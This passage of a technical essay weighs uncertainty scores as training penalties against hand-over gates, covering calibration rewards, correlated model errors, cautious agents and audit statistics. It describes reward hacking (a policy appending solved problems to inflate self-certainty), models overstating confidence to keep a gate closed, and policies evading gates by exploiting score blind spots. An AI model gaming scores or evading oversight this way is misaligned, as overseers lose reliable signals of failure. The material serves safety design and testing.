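|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers as reward | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Self-certainty as reward | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

A simplified example suggests how this can happen and why it may still harm a gate. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60% of attempts. On another, it gives the same wrong answer in 70% of attempts and the right one in 30%. If training pushes the model towards its most common answer to each question, it ends up always right on the first and always wrong on the second. Average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%. Before training, a gate could have detected that the attempts disagreed. Afterwards, the model is fully certain on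 both questions, so the gate can't use uncertainty to tell the wrong answer from the right one.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found the decline this example predicts in *No Free Lunch* (2025). They trained three small models on the same mathematics data, using self-certainty and two measures of low entropy as rewards. They show that all three rewards reduce the spread of the model's predictions. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, in some cases below its starting point. A version of the model with extensive mathematical training kept improving, which fits the idea that certainty is a good guide mainly where the model is already usually right.

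The paper's breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to 500 problems shows that even the early gain came partly from better formatting. After 20 updates, right answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288, but right answers in any format went from 291 to 289. After 40 updates, the total in any format was lower. The reported figure is 235, but the categories add up to 261, and the paper appears to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, also became rarer, so the model was probably reconsidering less.

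The two groups' results differ less than their conclusions do. Intuitor's version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1% on school mathematics after ten updates and 79.2% at the end of training, a small decline of the same kind.

The results also depend on how self-certainty is computed and used. When Zhao and colleagues scored answers with a frozen copy of the original model, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer, which raised self-certainty while accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model avoided this. Training directly through the gradients of self-certainty also led to collapse, as one would expect, since this method optimizes the score most directly and so leaves it most open to exploitation.

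The best evidence that self-certainty could still guide hand-overs after training comes from comparing its scores on right and wrong answers. Intuitor's model was more certain of all its answers, but its scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than those of the model trained on correct answers. If that holds, a gate could still use the score, but it would need a new threshold because the old one would let through far too many wrong answers. The comparison covers mathematics problems like those in training, and neither group ran a gate.

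In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) separated a model's level of confidence from its ranking of right answers above wrong ones. They worked in a related setting, where a small model trained for five rounds on its own answers. They restored the level without labelled answers by adjusting the model until its predictions had the same entropy as those of the calibrated model it started as. This worked nearly as well as an adjustment fitted to labelled answers. Several remedies for overconfidence preserved the level but did not improve the ranking. A designer can therefore fairly easily repair a model that has become uniformly too certain, but a model that is equally certain of its right and wrong answers needs new information.

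### Answers nobody can check

A calibration reward depends on whether each answer was right, and *Position* (2026) points out that the model cannot compute this itself. Mathematics problems and short factual questions come with an answer key, but medical advice and plans for a robot usually don't. Hand-over matters most in these cases.

Even with an answer key, the model learns the probability that the checker will accept its answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that exact matching can reject a valid answer because its wording isn't in the key. If a checker rejects one right answer in ten and accepts no wrong ones, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 0.9 probability of being right is 0.81, and a gate will call the expert too often. A lenient checker is more dangerous. Kalai and colleagues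 warn that language-model graders sometimes accept a confident bluff, and a model trained against such a grader would learn high confidence for those bluffs. Damani and colleagues reduced checker errors by keeping only mathematics problems with numerical answers, which narrows the training further.

Another limit comes from the way reinforcement learning explores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that a model learns only from the confidence values it produces during training. If it answers a question wrongly in all 32 attempts and states 0.95 each time, every attempt gets the same reward, so GRPO's comparison within the group provides no signal to lower the number. For a gate, these confident mistakes are the most important ones for training to correct.

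### When a hand-over lowers the reward

The proofs above assume that the stated confidence affects nothing except its own score. A gate breaks this assumption if it is active in training and each hand-over costs the model something. Suppose the model still receives c − (q − c)² for its answer but loses h whenever q is below the gate's threshold τ. If p is below τ, an accurate statement earns p² − h on average. Stating τ instead keeps the gate closed and earns p² − (τ − p)². The model gains by overstating its confidence whenever

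τ − p < √h.

With τ = 0.8 and a penalty of only 0.04 for triggering the gate, the model does best by stating 0.8 whenever its real chance of being correct, p, is between 0.6 and 0.8. The gate was meant to catch these questions. The width of this band is the square root of the penalty, so cutting the penalty to a quarter, 0.01, only halves the band. Questions with a much lower p still trigger the gate, so the damage is limited to cases near the threshold, but in many applications those are the most common cases. None of Damani and colleagues' models was subject to a gate, so their results do not show how quickly a real model would learn to overstate its confidence in this way.

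The distortion arises because the gate and the reward imply different thresholds. In Kalai and colleagues' scheme with t = 0.75, a penalty of 0.4 for handing over makes answering the better choice when p is above 0.65. If that penalty reflects the real burden of a hand-over, the designer should move the gate to 0.65, and the model then gains nothing by misstating its confidence. If the gate has to stay at 0.75 for safety, the designer should remove the penalty.

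A designer can also train the stated confidence first and add the hand-over gate only at deployment. Later training could still unintentionally bring back the penalty for handing over, for example if users give low ratings to answers that refer them to someone else and the developer trains on those ratings.

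## Choosing, combining and testing the two uses

A designer should usually start with a gate if they can train a useful policy without a penalty and have an expert who can respond in time. A penalty is the better choice when training fails without one or when nobody can take over. Many systems need both, and the gate should then use a different score from the penalty, because training tends to leave only the flaws that the penalty's score doesn't detect.

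### Five questions

The first two questions below can rule an option out. The other three shift the balance between the options that remain.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the policy be useful without a penalty? | Start with a gate | Use a penalty, or collect better data |
| Can an expert respond in time? | Gate | Penalty, or a gate with an automatic fallback |
| Can errors be undone? | A penalty alone may be enough | Gate with a cautious threshold |
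| Will training search long and hard? | Keep at least one score out of training | A light penalty is fairly safe |
| Can someone check behaviour without using the score? | Either, with regular tests | Keep the score out of training and restrict what the policy does alone |

A short trial can show whether training needs an uncertainty penalty. The designer trains a policy without one, runs it in a simulator and counts how often the hand-over gate would fire. If the gate would fire on most decisions, or if the policy does nothing meaningful, the designer needs a penalty or better data.

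Designers who cannot retrain their model can only use uncertainty as a hand-over trigger. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a gate for them that uses conformal prediction to find ambiguous cases and sends each one to the most suitable of several experts. It needed up to 91.3% fewer expert labels than methods that train a hand-over rule.

Whether an expert is available in time is partly a matter of cost. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rule for when a hand-over is worthwhile:

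expected loss if the policy acts > expected loss if the expert acts + cost of asking.

Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of causing $1,000 of damage, an operator would have a 1% chance, and calling the operator costs $5. The robot should call, because the expected loss is $50 if it continues alone and $15 if it calls, including the $5. But if the robot will tip over before the operator can respond, calling would not reduce the expected damage and would still cost $5.

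A larger model may be able to take over when no person could respond fast enough. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model proposes each action. When its uncertainty is high, a larger model reasons from scratch and supplies the action instead, although the larger model may make the same mistake.

A designer who chooses a gate must also choose between a threshold on an uncertainty score and a trained hand-over rule. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the two on blurred and noisy images. The trained rules did badly, and thresholds on uncertainty scores did better. One trained rule sometimes handed over less often when the penalty for handing over was lowered. But Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of values for each weight, gave uncertainty values so small that setting a threshold would be impractical.

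The third question matters because it determines how much harm a silent failure does. If a robot misplaces a parcel, someone can find it and the designer can correct the policy, but a robot that falls down a staircase may not get a second attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. An agent can't safely learn which is which by trying them. An uncertainty penalty doesn't help either, because both actions are equally unfamiliar, but a mentor who knows the answer can help.

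Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states can come close to its mentor's average performance, even when some errors are permanent, while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state applies to similar states. This assumption can fail in a blind spot, where a dangerous state may look like a safe one.

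The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. If d numbers describe a state, the worst-case total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2d + 1)/(2d + 2). Halving the average shortfall per step therefore takes 16 times as many steps when d = 1, and about 4 million times as many when d = 10.

The earlier probability model gives a rough guide to the fourth question. If the score has a 1% chance of missing each flaw and a call is a tenth as bad as a failure, the penalty is better than the gate only if training compares at most 11 flawed behaviours (n ≤ 11). Nobody can count n in a real training run, but a long search probably compares more than that.

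The last question is whether the designer can recognise bad behaviour without the score, for example with an answer key, an accurate simulator or a person who inspects the result. Such a check lets the designer tune λ and notice when the policy has found a blind spot, which the training curves may not show.

Different features of the same task often call for different uses of uncertainty. If a hospital robot can learn only from recordings, its designer needs a training penalty, and if the robot could also injure a patient, the designer needs a hand-over trigger as well.

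### A second score for the gate

A decisive training penalty removes the flaws that its uncertainty score detects, so a hand-over gate that uses the same score has none left to detect. In the earlier model, with m = 0.01 and n = 100, the penalised policy fails silently in 63.4% of cases with or without such a gate.

The gate could instead use a second score that played no part in training and misses flaws independently of the first. In 63.4% of cases, training would still settle on a flaw that the first score missed, but the second score would miss only 1% of those flaws. Silent failures would fall to 0.634 × 0.01, or 0.63%.

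| Design | Silent failure | Hand-over | Sound autonomous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score as gate, no penalty | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Both scores as gates, no penalty | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0% |
| First score as penalty and gate | 63.4% | 0% | 36.6% |
| First score as penalty, independent second score as gate | 0.63% | 62.8% | 36.6% |
| The same, but the second score shares half the first one's blind spots | 32% | 31.4% | 36.6% |

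When the two scores are independent, using one as a training penalty and the other as a hand-over gate leads to fewer silent failures and fewer hand-overs than a single gate. Using both scores as gates is even safer, but the expert then does almost all the work.

The benefit depends heavily on how independent the two scores' misses are. Let x be the share of the first score's misses that the second score also misses. The combination has fewer silent failures than the single gate only if x is below 0.01/0.634, or about 1.6%. If a call is a tenth as bad as a failure, having fewer calls makes up for some extra failures, and the combination is better overall as long as x is below 8%.

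In practice, a penalty rarely stops a policy from choosing any high-scoring actions, so a gate that reuses the penalty's score can still help. Seo and colleagues' filter more than halved the penalised policy's failure rate in the block task, although it used the same kind of score as the penalty. The penalty had probably left many high-scoring actions in place, and the filter also checked for known kinds of failure. A gate on the old score is therefore worth keeping, but the second score is needed to catch the risks that the old one misses.

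### How independent can two scores be?

Retraining the same network from new random weights gives the least independence. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers. Two classifiers' errors overlapped most when only their starting weights differed, and progressively less when they differed in training settings, architecture, training objective and dataset, in that order. Combining a standard classifier with 76.5% accuracy and a very differently trained one with 75.5% gave 83.4% accuracy. This suggests fitting the second score on different data, not only with a different network.

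The second score can also measure how unusual an answer looks. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a network to predict fixed features of familiar inputs and uses the network's prediction error as the uncertainty score. The method was designed to make best-of-n sampling more cautious, but a gate could use the same score. It might catch an answer that every reward model overrates, as long as the answer also looks unusual.

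Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For one pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, the figure was 99.87%. At the average rate, a hand-over trigger that relies on a second model disagreeing would miss 60% of the questions that both models get wrong.

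Kim and colleagues found that models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and notes that an unusual architecture may not be enough to prevent this.

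Voting among many models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. Averaging three equally good forecasters removes only about 15% of the variance of their errors when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53% when it is 0.2.

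Programs written by different people can also fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe a 1984 test of 27 programs that students at two universities wrote separately from one specification. Of these, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of a million test inputs, but joint failures were much more common than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Similarly, if the sun blinds a robot's camera, every score that relies on the camera may miss the danger, however different the networks are. A score based on a laser range-finder would probably still work.

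Independence is hard to verify because only the flaws that the first score misses are informative. To show with 95% confidence that x, the share of these flaws that the second score also misses, is below 1%, the second score has to be tested on at least 299 of them and catch every one. If the first score misses 1% of flaws, finding 299 that it misses takes about 30,000 known flaws.

A policy trained with an uncertainty penalty can make it easier to find a second score that catches harmful actions the first score misses, because training concentrates the policy on those actions. The designer can run the policy in an accurate simulator, collect the harmful actions that the first score missed, and count how many the second score flags. But if the designer then retrains the policy until the second score looks good, that score comes under selection pressure too.

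### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that is cautious in its objective and also asks for help. The agent considers many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions, and updates its belief in each one by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

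1. It takes the most probable world-models until together they cover more than a share β of its belief.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value among those models. Call this value Y.
3. It draws one world-model at random according to its beliefs, along with one guess about how the mentor behaves, and computes the value X of letting that mentor act in that world.
4. It hands over to the mentor if X > Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number, or if Y = 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

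Suppose a delivery robot has three world-models, with values between 0 and 1 for each route.

| World-model | Belief | Cross the yard | Take the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes are safe | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The yard has a hidden pit | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both routes have a hidden pit | 2% | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the robot considers only the first model and prefers the yard. With β = 0.95, it considers the first two and prefers the corridor, so Y = 0.6. If it then draws the first model and a mentor who crosses the yard, X = 0.9, and with Z uniform between 0 and 2 it hands over 15% of the time. With β = 0.99, it considers all three models, both routes have a worst-case value of 0, and the robot always asks.

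Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if its designers could not have described the event. Only the mentor might cause it. Their bound simplifies to

probability of ever causing the event first ≤ (1 − β)/w,

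where w is the agent's initial belief in a world-model that matches reality until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. If w is one in a million, keeping this probability below 1% requires a β above 0.99999999. A period in which the mentor acts first could raise w considerably.

The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's real policy are among the agent's hypotheses, and that the rewards it actually receives stay above some positive minimum. The safety result also requires the agent's world-models to include one in which the event ends all reward. These assumptions play the same role as an accurate uncertainty score in a penalty. The agent always gives some weight to the truth, so every danger appears in at least one of its models.

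The agent can also be computed only with very simple models, and the results about performance and asking include no limit on how long they take to hold. Because the safety result covers any unprecedented event, the agent avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones.

### Caution learned from 2,000 networks

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, built a small working system that can ask for help. The system sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training, the system sees pictures of clothing or letters and receives no reward for them.

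Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks to predict the reward. The k-of-N procedure then draws N of these networks, picks the k that predict the lowest reward for the current policy, and improves the policy against those. It repeats this 100 times, with new networks each time. The networks all predict a reward of 0.25 for help, but their predictions for calling a boot a "7" differ, so preparing for the worst case favours help even though nobody told the system that it was the safe action.

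With k = 1, N = 20 and the procedure applied to each image separately, the policy asked for help on 89% of clothing images, 68% of letters and 2% of digits. A policy based on a single network asked for help on about 2% of clothing images. The letters on which the cautious policy did not ask for help were mostly ones that look like digits, such as O and S. Guessing that they are digits is reasonable here, but it would be a weakness in a system that had to tell the letter O from a zero.

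When the procedure instead optimised one policy for all the clothing images together, requests for help fell from 89% to 29%. To see how this can happen, suppose one network predicts that the best guess earns 1 on image A and 0 on image B, while a second network predicts the reverse. If each image is judged separately, the worst case for guessing is 0, so asking is better. But if the images are judged together, both networks predict that guessing earns an average of 0.5, which is more than the 0.25 earned by asking. A cautious objective that averages over many situations can therefore lead to an incautious decision in each one. A gate avoids this problem by checking every decision separately.

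The system also had to learn that help was reliable. When the networks trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, preparing for the worst case no longer led to more requests for help, because the networks had too little data to learn the value of help.

In another version, the input showed whether help was available, and some wrong answers had larger penalties than others. When help was unavailable, the cautious policies never asked for it and tended to choose answers with smaller penalties. This caution also affected familiar images. With help available and each digit treated separately, the most cautious policy named 84% of digits correctly and asked for help on about 10%, while the least cautious named 99% correctly.

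A simple driving game gave similar results for sequences of decisions. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but on the road afterwards. The more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. However, the method assumes that the effects of every action are known, so it covers uncertainty about rewards but not about what will happen next. It also stores a separate entry for every state, which would be impossible for most robots.

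Both designs use the same models to act cautiously and to decide when to ask for help. If all the models miss a danger, the system neither acts cautiously nor asks. Cohen and Hutter's assumptions rule this out, but it can happen in a system built from neural networks. Such a system could still benefit from a gate that uses a separate score.

### Testing the score, the gate and the threshold

To check whether training is exploiting the score, the designer can save the policy at several checkpoints and run each one in an accurate simulator, measuring the share of states scoring below the threshold in which the policy acts harmfully. If that share rises from 1% at the first checkpoint to 6% at the last, training is probably finding blind spots, even if the average score has improved. It is useful to compare the results with those of a policy trained without the penalty, since that policy can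 also reach blind spots by exploiting the learned model.

Running the policy without the gate, also in a simulator, and recording when the gate would have fired shows how much the gate contributes. Suppose the policy takes 50 harmful actions in 1,000 decisions, and the gate would have caught 45. After more training, it takes 10 harmful actions in 1,000 decisions, and the gate would have caught 2. The policy has become much safer on its own, but silent failures have risen from 5 to 8. If the policy was trained with a gate, this test also shows how much it depends on one.

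The designer should then recalibrate the threshold on states that the finished policy visits. If the old threshold flagged 5% of the held-out recordings but now flags 40% of states, the policy is probably reaching states that its training data doesn't cover. If the old threshold now flags almost no states, the policy may be competent or may have learned to keep the score low. A new threshold restores the intended false-alarm rate in both cases but doesn't improve how the score ranks states, so the designer should also check whether failures are more common among the highest-scoring states.

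### Auditing the decisions that nobody reviewed

The designer can look for silent failures with a random audit, in which a person checks a random sample of the decisions the policy made alone. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding no failures in N decisions would be 0.99ᴺ, which first drops below 5% at N = 299. If an audit of 299 decisions finds no failures, the designer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 decisions without a failure. To allow for one failure and still show a rate below 1%, the designer needs to audit 473 decisions.

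The bound applies to the average over all autonomous decisions. If 0.5% of them happen near a staircase and the policy always fails there, an audit of 299 decisions has a 22% chance of including none of them. The designer should therefore sample dangerous situations separately. Repeated audits also weaken the evidence. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% passes about one audit in twenty, so a designer who keeps making changes that don't help has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

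Auditing with language models costs less than auditing with people, but the models may make the same mistakes as the policy. When Kim and colleagues used language models as judges, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The overstatement was especially large for models from the judge's own developer.

An audit is most useful when the hand-over rate falls. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks less over time because it has learned to match its mentor, but a policy trained against the uncertainty score can also hand over less by moving into the score's blind spots. The invented figures below show two policies whose hand-over rates have fallen equally.

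| Per 1,000 decisions | Before | After, competence | After, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Made by the policy alone | 900 | 980 | 980 |
| Silent failures | 9 | 5 | 49 |
| Failures expected in an audit of 299 | 3 | 1.5 | 15 |

The designer can't use the hand-over rate to distinguish the last two columns, but can almost certainly distinguish them by auditing 299 decisions. Slight evasion is harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the designer has to audit about 2,300 decisions before the change and as many after it.

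Replaying situations that used to trigger the gate is an additional test that takes less work. It shows whether the policy has become more competent and now handles them safely, or has learned to get past the gate by switching to a different harmful action with a low uncertainty score.
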